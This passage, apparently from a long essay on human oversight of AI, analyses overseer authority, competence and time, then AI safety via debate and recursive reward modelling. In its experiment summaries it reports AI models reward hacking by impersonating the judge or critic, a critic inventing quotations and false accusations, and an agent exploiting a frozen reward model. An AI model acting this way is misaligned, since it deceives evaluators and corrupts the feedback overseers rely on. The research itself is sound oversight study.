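Chan and colleagues propose measurements for learning more about the gap. One is the share of their time researchers spend on oversight, which companies could track with software fairly easily. Another is the number of defects people later find in AI-generated work that had received different amounts of review. The second would take much more effort to collect, but a company could use it to learn whether an extra ten minutes of checking catches more defects.

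## Are the three conditions separate, and are they enough?

Authority, competence and time are separate in that an overseer can lack any one of them while having the other two, and each shortage has its own remedy. If a company gives its code reviewers ten more minutes and they catch no more defects, they were probably not short of time. They may not understand the code well enough to see what is wrong with it, or they may report defects that nobody fixes, and more time helps with neither problem.

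The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, also recommends separate remedies for each condition. For expertise, it recommends an up-to-date list of the skills each role requires. For authority, it recommends a formal right to "stop the line", which means halting the entire system without fear of reprisal. For time, it recommends a cap on each shift's workload, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. A workload cap would not help a pharmacist who has no reject button, because the pharmacist would still lack authority.

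### How the conditions affect each other

Separate conditions can still influence each other. A pharmacist who pauses the midnight update uses her authority to get more time. She can use that time to phone a colleague who knows how the agent tends to go wrong, which makes up for a gap in her own competence. Competence can also affect authority. The EDPS observed in its 2025 TechDispatch that operators who feel unqualified may defer to a system's apparent expertise, so they don't use their power to override it.

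Competence also shortens review. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger's *Two-component model of security inspection* compared 334 airport screeners with 82 others who had each spent about 29 hours on a computer training program. All of them judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a homemade bomb. The trained screeners were much better at telling the dangerous bags from the harmless ones. When they correctly spotted a bomb, they took 5.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the untrained group. The paper does not report that the training was assigned at random, so the trained group may have been better to begin with.

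### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how the conditions might combine. It is an illustration and does not come from fitting data:

chance of correction = *a* × *c* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

Here *a* is the chance that an override takes effect, *c* is the chance that the overseer would see the error given unlimited time, *t* is the time she has, and *τ* is the time scale of the task. When *t* = *τ*, her chance of seeing the error is 63% of *c*. Doubling her time raises it to 86% of *c*.

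The shape of the time factor comes from research on visual search. If someone looks at random places in an image, each additional second gives her the same chance of finding a target she has not yet found. Ghylin and colleagues fitted a curve based on this idea to the screeners' results, and it matched them fairly well. Their version also includes time spent on things other than searching, such as deciding, so very short reviews may achieve even less than the formula suggests. The formula may also fit guideline reviews less well, because checking a guideline is quite different from scanning a suitcase.

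Suppose *a* is 0.5, *c* is 0.8 and *t* equals *τ*.

| Change | Chance of correction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Twice the time | 0.35 |
| Perfect competence (*c* = 1) | 0.32 |
| Full authority (*a* = 1) | 0.51 |

Full authority helps most because authority was the weakest factor. The share of errors corrected cannot exceed the smallest of the three factors. With *a* at 0.5, a perfectly competent overseer with unlimited time would correct only half of the errors.

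Other starting points give a different order. If the pharmacist with ten seconds per proposal has a reject button that always works, *c* is 0.95 and *τ* is three minutes, she would correct about 5% of errors. Perfect competence would add less than one percentage point, but three minutes per proposal would raise the figure to 60%.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that changing one factor does not affect the others, which the airport study makes doubtful. If training raised *c* to 1 in the table's example and also cut *τ* by a third, the chance of correction would be 0.39 instead of 0.32.

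Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose a pharmacist can easily see half of an agent's errors but none of the others, and has the power to reject only half of all the errors. With unlimited time, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. But she corrects half of all the errors if the ones she can reject are the ones she can see, and none if they are the ones she can't. The second case could well occur if a hospital lets pharmacists reject routine changes but reserves specialised ones for a committee, and the pharmacist is a specialist who sees only the errors in specialised changes.

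Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that, for catastrophic risk, multiplying the same factors in every case would hide important differences in how things go wrong. The formula here also ignores correct outputs that an overseer spoils. It helps show why one missing condition can waste the other two, but it is not suitable for predicting an error rate.

### Does an overseer need anything else?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They propose four conditions:

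- causal power, the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
- self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly.

On their account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. She is effective if she also has fitting intentions.

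Causal power corresponds to the working means of refusal that authority requires. A broken stop button gives nobody causal power. Freedom from penalty corresponds less closely to causal power, because Sterz and colleagues distinguish fake options from real but unattractive ones. The Robodebt clerks had a real option to stop and check, so on both their account and the EDPS's, the pressure on the clerks would be mainly a problem of intentions.

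Epistemic access is close to competence. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they take it to mean both knowing what to do and being able to do it, which overlaps with several of their conditions. Defining competence more narrowly, as the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, avoids most of that overlap.

Self-control partly corresponds to the time condition, which includes attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. That person has hours available but little attention. Drunkenness and severe lack of sleep also reduce attention, and a lighter caseload would not fix either.

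Authority, competence and time mostly don't cover fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person could have full authority, an excellent understanding of the system and plenty of time for every file, and would use all of them to do harm.

Ordinary lack of motivation is probably more common. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about some other approaches, including concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but these were not necessarily the ones the AI had graded wrongly. More time would have helped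 them, but it would not have guaranteed that they checked the answers the AI got wrong.

Motivation also has its own remedies, such as making the work more varied or removing conflicting duties. A hiring manager whose job is to invite the strongest candidates may be reluctant to correct an unfair ranking if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper. The company could remove this conflict by having someone else correct the ranking. Motivation is therefore a further condition by the same test that separates authority, competence and time, and those three are not enough without it.

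The number of conditions depends on how one divides them. In a talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), Langer and Sterz themselves reduced the four conditions to three by merging self-control with causal power. They kept "fitting intentions" as a separate condition.

Even an overseer who meets all three conditions cannot make up for a bad system. If the system makes 1,000 errors and she corrects 90% of them, 100 remain. The EDPS checklist advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

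### When the only remedy is too drastic

Gaube and colleagues instead divide the ability to intervene into two parts. "Oversight capability" is whether the overseer is able to act, and it covers permission, skill, willingness and coordination with other overseers. "Intervention feasibility" is whether a suitable action is available and viable in the circumstances, and it covers the effort and cost of an intervention and the harm it might do.

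The distinction exposes a gap in the three conditions. Suppose the pharmacist's reject button works, but pressing it freezes the whole drug library and blocks an urgent correction to another drug. She has the right to press it, knows the opioid limit is wrong and has plenty of time, yet rejecting the proposal may do more harm than good. Designers of self-driving cars face a similar problem. A working group at the seminar that Langer and colleagues describe asked whether a "safe state" exists for a vehicle that a remote overseer wants to stop.

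The simplest repair is to say that authority requires a means of correction proportionate to the error. But capability is too broad to show by itself what remedy is needed. An employer who learns that a reviewer lacks capability still has to find out whether she needs permission, training or a reason to care.

### Is information a fourth condition?

The pharmacist with the misleading summary knew a lot about opioids but lacked one fact about the guideline. Someone can therefore have knowledge but lack information, and a lack of information needs a different remedy from a lack of knowledge.

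Several lists treat information as a separate condition. The law firm DLA Piper says that an overseer needs "authority, competence, independence, time and information". Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether a relevant sign of trouble is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. A hospital could fail at any of these points. The guideline might be missing, or the pharmacist might overlook it on the ninth tab of a crowded screen or misunderstand which patients it covers.

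This objection is right for anyone trying to repair oversight, and they should examine knowledge and information separately. Both are kept under competence here because each helps determine whether the overseer can recognise the error. In the model, a shortage of either lowers *c*. They are also hard to judge separately, since a page of computer logs that informs an engineer is useless to most pharmacists. Splitting competence in two would lengthen the list without changing the case for authority or time.

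### Is time only a resource for competence?

Neither Sterz and colleagues nor Gaube and colleagues treat time as a separate condition. Sterz and colleagues describe time pressure as undermining the conditions they do list, mainly epistemic access. If extra time only helps an overseer understand the case better, time might be part of competence.

This objection gains force from an argument about scalable oversight, the attempt to let weaker overseers supervise more capable AI. Shlegeris (2024) argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that the more central case is an AI that takes many actions, each of which a human could understand after a lot of work, not the AI people usually picture, whose actions no human could ever understand. The difficulty is then the amount of work, because a company could investigate any one action thoroughly but not all of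 them.

Suppose an overseer has one hour per action, *τ* is 40 hours, and *a* and *c* are both 1. She would catch about 2.5% of the errors. If an AI assistant cut *τ* to two hours, she would catch about 39%, although in both cases she could find every error with enough time. Shlegeris sees reducing the human time needed for each judgement as a central purpose of scalable oversight. If more capable models learn more from each example, researchers might also train a model on fewer judgements and spend more time on each.

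Time is still a separate condition from competence. Research on inspection distinguishes tasks limited by resources, in which people do better the longer they look, from tasks limited by data, in which looking longer does not help because the information is not there. Many tasks have both limits, so performance rises with time and then levels off. The pharmacist who spent an hour on a misleading summary had reached the point where more time no longer helped.

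Time also matters after the overseer has understood the problem. A pharmacist may work out at one in the morning that the limit is wrong, but the limit went live at midnight. Sterz and colleagues note that extreme time pressure can also remove causal power, for instance when an override is available for only a split second. Shlegeris likewise separates oversight that can't handle enough cases on its budget from oversight whose verdicts arrive too late. A larger team may clear the backlog without speeding up any single verdict.

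Shlegeris accepts that the argument has a limit. Some actions could be so subtle that checking one would use up the AI project's whole budget, and then it wouldn't matter whether the company was unable to understand the action or just couldn't afford to. The argument also assumes that early transformative models won't be much smarter than people, so it weakens as models get smarter. A commenter on the post added that obfuscated arguments, in which a flaw is very hard to locate, pose a difficulty that isn't purely quantitative.

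### Does oversight belong to organisations?

The pharmacist in our example works alone, but real oversight often involves many people. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects a single AI-written report, while a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many reports. A committee can restrict the software to certain patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. The radiologist does not need the power to withdraw the software if someone who has that power listens to her.

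An organisation can therefore have authority, competence and time even if no single member has all three, but it can still fail to combine them. England's exam regulator had advisers who could judge its grading algorithm and officials who could drop it, but students still received the grades. The person who sees the problem has to reach someone who can act before the reaction window closes. If an engineer spots the opioid error at six in the evening but the committee doesn't meet until Thursday, the limit goes live anyway. The EDPS checklist recommends a documented procedure for settling disagreements between overseers, or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence, with senior management as the last resort.

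Adding people can also make each of them less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two officially designated overseers. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 60% of errors. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would catch 84%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 35%, together they would catch about 58%, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer alone.

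## What does debate give the human judge, and what does it assume?

Two reviewers who rely on each other can catch fewer errors than one careful reviewer. Debate is meant to prevent this by training two AI systems to compete for the judge's verdict, so that each has a reason to find fault with the other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

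### The rules of the game

The simplest version has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and five steps:

1. Alice and Bob receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The instruction might be: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
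5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training adjusts both to win more often.

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate doesn't cover the beaches or the weather, because it follows one chain of objections instead of listing every consideration. If Alice was trying hard to win and the passport was the best objection available, the judge can infer that the others were weaker.

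That inference depends on the debaters' skill and on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where the claim holds, telling the truth is the best way to win, so training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. The claim needs to be tested in each setting. After training, the model can answer questions directly, without a debate each time.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a first test using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the pictures. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify any, which makes lying harder than it is in words.

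### Checking one step out of 1,024

Suppose a hospital's software estimates the level of an opioid in a patient's blood every minute for 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours). A fixed rule calculates each estimate from the one before. Alice claims a final level that is much too low. At 30 seconds per step, a pharmacist would need more than eight hours to check the whole calculation.

In a debate, Alice must also state the level after 512 minutes. Bob has worked out the true figures. If Alice's figure for minute 512 is right, the error lies in the second half, and if it is wrong, there is an error in the first half. Bob names the faulty half, Alice gives the figure at its midpoint, and Bob chooses again. Each choice halves the disputed stretch, so ten choices reduce it from 1,024 steps to one.

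After these ten halvings, Alice might claim 49.6 units at minute 700 and 27.7 units at minute 701, when the rule allows a fall of only 0.05. The pharmacist checks that single step and rules for Bob. Spreading the error over hundreds of small steps would not help Alice, because Bob always picks a stretch that starts with a right figure and ends with a wrong one. If Alice had told the truth from the beginning, every step would pass and Bob could not win.

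The pharmacist saves almost all of the eight hours. She also needs less skill, since she has to apply the rule once and doesn't have to understand how the software models a patient over 17 hours.

The procedure works only if the rule involves no chance, a limit that matters in medicine. If the software adds random variation at each step, Alice can choose variations that are each plausible but almost impossible in combination, so no single step will look wrong.

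### How hard a question can the judge settle?

Irving and colleagues generalize this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube.

Write the judge's verdict on a question *q* as *H*(*q*). Without help, the judge can settle only questions that are easy enough to work out directly. If one AI system may offer a piece of evidence *x*, the judge can settle questions of the form

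∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*),

which means that some *x* exists that makes the judge say yes. If an opponent may reply with *y*, the form becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

which means that Alice can say something that makes the judge say yes whatever Bob replies. Each extra turn adds another ∃ or ∀ and brings harder questions within reach.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle every question in *PSPACE*. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play. A beginner can't work out the winner, but can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

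The result assumes optimal play, in which both debaters always make the best possible move however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little of a debate the judge has to read. In a calculation of *s* elementary operations, Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and the two inputs behind it, which total at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits.

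This is a large saving in bits, but the number of bits doesn't measure how much time a human judge needs. In the theory, every operation is simple enough to check against a small table, but a human judge may need an hour to understand a single disputed sentence about drug metabolism.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Bob beat Alice over the opioid calculation because Bob knew the true figure at every midpoint. Suppose Bob knows only that the final level is wrong, perhaps because a blood test contradicts it, and can't redo the calculation. If just one step is faulty and Bob guesses at each of the ten halvings, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding that step.

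The obfuscated arguments problem arises when a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts that are very hard to check. Both debaters may know that the argument contains an error, yet neither can say where. Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it had come up in experiments.

The judge has no good default when Bob insists that an argument has a flaw but can't locate it. If she always accepts such arguments, Alice can win with false ones, and if she always rejects them, Bob can defeat true ones.

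One earlier solution makes Alice write out a complete argument that a person could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. This requirement removes much of debate's appeal, because the debaters can no longer explore only the disputed part of the argument and leave most of it unwritten.

In prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, Alice (the prover) still breaks the claim into parts, but Bob (the estimator) now gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the faulty one. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

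Suppose Alice presents a program with 100 parts and a bug that neither debater can locate. Bob gives each part a 99% chance of working. Alice can challenge one of these estimates, but because she doesn't know where the bug is, she gains no more on average than she would by guessing at random. Bob therefore wins without finding the bug. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that an honest Bob can do this with about as much computation as Alice uses.

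The protocol can reject true claims. In the same example, if the program has no bug but Alice's argument requires all 100 parts to work for certain, Bob's small doubts are enough to defeat it. Alice can win only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Overlapping tests might provide one, because the program could still be sound if a few of them were unreliable. But Alice may be unable to find a stable argument for some true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these rejections as a loss of usefulness but not of safety, since an honest Bob still beats false arguments.

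The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the project found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The guarantees also require the debaters to reach an equilibrium in which Bob responds almost as well as possible to Alice's strategy. Training may not produce such an equilibrium.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested debate with two copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, arguing about reading-comprehension questions. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful, and they did not become more truthful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, and argue that the models' size does not fully explain it. But a model this small may have struggled with passages of several thousand words, so the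 experiment is weak evidence of what today's best models would do.

### What if the AI just knows more?

The theory treats the AI as a much faster calculator than the judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argued in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) that this picture is probably wrong. They think an advanced AI's main advantage is more likely to be knowledge of facts about the world that people have not learned. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve problems that are extremely hard in general. It probably succeeds because it has learned which proteins nature makes.

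Learned knowledge may not break down into steps that a judge can check. Suppose Alice says that a mole is cancerous because it resembles thousands of others in the training data. The pharmacist's one-line check has no obvious equivalent here. Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty when they wrote that debaters can't usefully argue over a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin. If the hospital can show the old images, the debaters could argue over smaller and smaller groups of them, but the judge would still need to be able to interpret the last few images.

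Lechner and colleagues also point out that debaters in training do not know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn this from the verdicts. In some of the mathematical cases they construct, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a few mistakes.

Wrong verdicts do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning from labelled examples. There, the share of mistakes can eventually fall to about the share of wrong labels. For debate, Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which each wrong verdict leads to several mistakes. These are worst cases and don't predict how a real training run would go, but they give a reason to worry even if the judge is usually right.

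### Does a critic help a weak judge?

Two studies from 2024 shaped later experiments. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a passage that the judge could not see, and found that debate helped both human judges and weaker language models. Kenton and colleagues used only language models as judges. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Part of the benefit in the first study may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden passage.

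Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether to agree, and both argued their case. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, only the proposer argued.

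The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are correct.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score with debate (points) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
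|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover only reviewed cases in which the judge's verdict was right. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler instruction, so the exact sizes of the gains depend on the instruction used.

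Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Approving fewer wrong solutions is especially valuable in training, where the model learns from each approval.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judges often summarised the critic's objection without checking it. The second problem also occurs in hospitals, when doctors accept a computer's suggestion without checking it.

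Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at checking solutions. The common argument that checking is easier than solving did not predict where debate would help, because every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the models in the two pairs that gained nothing.

With five pairs, this explanation is only a reasonable hypothesis. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't separate them, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable. The critic was free to agree with the proposer. In an online discussion, *When does debate help a weak judge*, a reader objected that this sounded more like a grader with an assistant than a debate, and the researchers accepted that their version was not adversarial.

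Rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdict. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full exchange. This helps a person short of time, because one independent criticism is much quicker to read than a long argument. This result may not hold once the critic is trained to win.

### What happens when models train to win?

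Kenton, Janzer and colleagues carried out that training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI judge's scores to train another model. It is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model learns to get high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. The model in training wrote a solution as the solver, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

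The researchers had an answer key but kept it out of the main training run, so they could see when the judge was fooled. For comparison, they trained one model with the judge but no critic, and another directly on the answer key.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to manipulate the judge. It inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic, used authoritative language, and sometimes declared the problem flawed. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

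With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as it had been at the start. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between judge-only training and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. A company that trains a model on questions without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so it doesn't know when to stop training.

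The debates that produced this result had word limits. In early runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

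Even with limits, the critic did not learn to review solutions fairly. In one version, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding earned no reward. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems.

The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. It invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the judge more accurate. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found little benefit from rebuttals, probably because their critics had not learned to bluff. With the stronger judge, Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from a reply either.

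A further test bears on the claim that it is harder to tell a lie than to refute one. The researchers used an answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, but a critic trained just to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, so the difficulty seems to have been in persuading the judge.

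Other training experiments are less encouraging. Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, used easier mathematics problems and found that the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a less demanding substitute for training, which is to generate several arguments and select the ones most likely to win. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. All of these experiments used language models as judges and problems with definite answers, whereas a judge can check much less on questions of value or policy.

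### How well do people judge debates?

Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might dismiss any argument that contradicts what she already believes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in five experiments with 507 human judgements in total. They used unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", as topics, and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about their topic.

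In the main experiment, each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement with debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less impressive than it sounds. About half of the gain only brought people up to 50%, the score expected from guessing. The other group also started ten points higher. The final scores alone differed by about nine points, which could easily be chance with roughly 90 people in each group.

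Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Confident judgements were also more reliable. Three-quarters of those made with at least 85% confidence were correct, but only 28% of all judgements were that confident. A developer could use only those verdicts, but would then have to collect almost four for every one it kept.

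The same study found mixed results when language models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop may be due to chance.

People may judge differently when they know which answer the AI prefers and that the AI is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question a language model that they knew was mostly right. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

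Those who saw both arguments finished with 73% correct, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. But those who saw both arguments did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones where oversight matters. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis behind this second result, and the debate was very short, with only one pair of arguments.

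A skilled debater might also exploit judges' biases deliberately. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports on 196 written explanations that judges gave for their verdicts in debates where one side used an argument designed to trigger a bias. The judges sided with that debater in 121 cases (62%), and no type of reasoning in their explanations protected them. We can't tell from this figure alone how many of those verdicts were wrong, because a debater can also use a manipulative argument for a true answer.

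A debate may do harm even if every statement in it is true and the judge reaches the correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has several honest ways to win, and can choose which facts to present, how to frame them and in what order. Suppose Alice defends a safe dosing rule using only accurate examples, all of which show AI agents catching nurses' mistakes. The pharmacist rightly approves the rule, but she also comes to trust the agents more than they deserve and checks the next fifty proposals less carefully.

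Holland and colleagues support the point with a mathematical model, not an experiment on people. In the model, a debater slants each report too slightly to affect the verdict, but the slant adds up over many rounds. They propose having the opponent look for consistent slants across several rounds. This reduces the effect they studied but gives the judge more work.

### What the judge still has to bring

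Debate can give a judge competence by showing her where to look. In the opioid calculation, it replaces a question she couldn't answer in a working day with one she can answer in 30 seconds. Debate lowers *τ* in the formula from the previous section, the time scale of the task, and may raise *c*, the chance that she would see the error with unlimited time.

Debate works only if the judge is reliable on the final step and at least one debater can find that step. According to the experiments, the judge must also check the critic's objection rather than trust it. A debate that ends with a question about ventilated patients helps a pharmacist much more than one that ends with a question about the dosing software's code.

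The time saved on each question may disappear when there are many questions. The debates in the study by Carro and colleagues were at most 600 words long, or about three minutes of reading. If a developer needed 100,000 verdicts to train a model, the reading alone would take 5,000 hours, roughly a year's work for three people. Having three people vote on each debate would triple the reading time. For a system that takes actions, Irving and colleagues envisage a separate debate for each action during training.

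One proposal for saving time is to train a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and let it decide most debates. But the solver and critic would then be trying to persuade a fixed AI judge, much like the one that Kenton and colleagues' models learned to exploit. People would still have to judge enough debates themselves to notice when the model's predictions were wrong.

Verdicts do influence a model's behavior during training, because they set the rewards. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training on the verdicts overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak.

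Once a system is deployed, its developer may never run another debate. A hospital could arrange debates about its agent's proposals, but a pharmacist without a reject button still couldn't act on her verdict.

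## What does recursive reward modelling give the human evaluator, and what does it assume?

Recursive reward modelling gives the human evaluator AI assistants that are supposed to work for her, whereas debate gives the judge two AI systems that work against each other. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed the method for tasks whose results people can't evaluate alone, perhaps because the results are too technical or complex, or because their effects take years to appear.

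### Reward modelling

An AI system in training makes far more attempts at a task than people could score. In reward modelling, people score or compare a sample of the attempts, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The reward model then scores the other attempts, and the system learns to earn high scores. The system thus learns from people what counts as a good result and works out for itself how to achieve it.

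The agent may also learn to fool the reward model. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment with Atari games in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The score the reward model gave the agent kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. People can correct such loopholes by giving feedback during training, but they then have to keep doing so until training ends.

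### Helpers for the next task

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to write 150-page reports recommending dosing rules, each with 400 citations. At five minutes per citation, a pharmacist would need 33 hours just to check the citations in one draft. Recursive reward modelling would proceed like this:

1. The pharmacist trains helpers on tasks she can judge herself. One helper reads a sentence and the paper it cites, and reports whether the paper supports the sentence. Another repeats the dose calculations, and a third summarises chapters.
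2. The report writer, a more capable AI, produces two drafts.
3. The helpers examine both drafts. They might report that citation 212 covers only ventilated patients and that one table confuses pounds with kilograms.
4. The pharmacist looks at the flagged passages and the summaries, and chooses the better draft.
5. Many such choices train a reward model, which trains the report writer.

Once trained, the report writer can help people evaluate work on a harder task, such as planning a hospital's whole research programme. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people directly below. As the chain grows, the human does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to the helpers.

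### What has to be true for this to work?

Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn what people want accurately enough from their feedback, and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They acknowledge that the second assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions. A pharmacist who can't work out whether a drug is safe can't evaluate a bare "yes" either. She could ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

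The method also requires people to divide the evaluation so that it covers everything that matters. The hospital's three helpers could approve every citation, calculation and summary in a draft that leaves out the one trial in which patients died. If evaluators prefer such drafts, training gives the report writer no incentive to include unfavourable trials. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for gaps, but that would solve the problem only if the second AI notices the missing trial.

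They left open whether mistakes by one helper would lead to larger mistakes in the next system, or whether the process could correct itself.

### How errors add up

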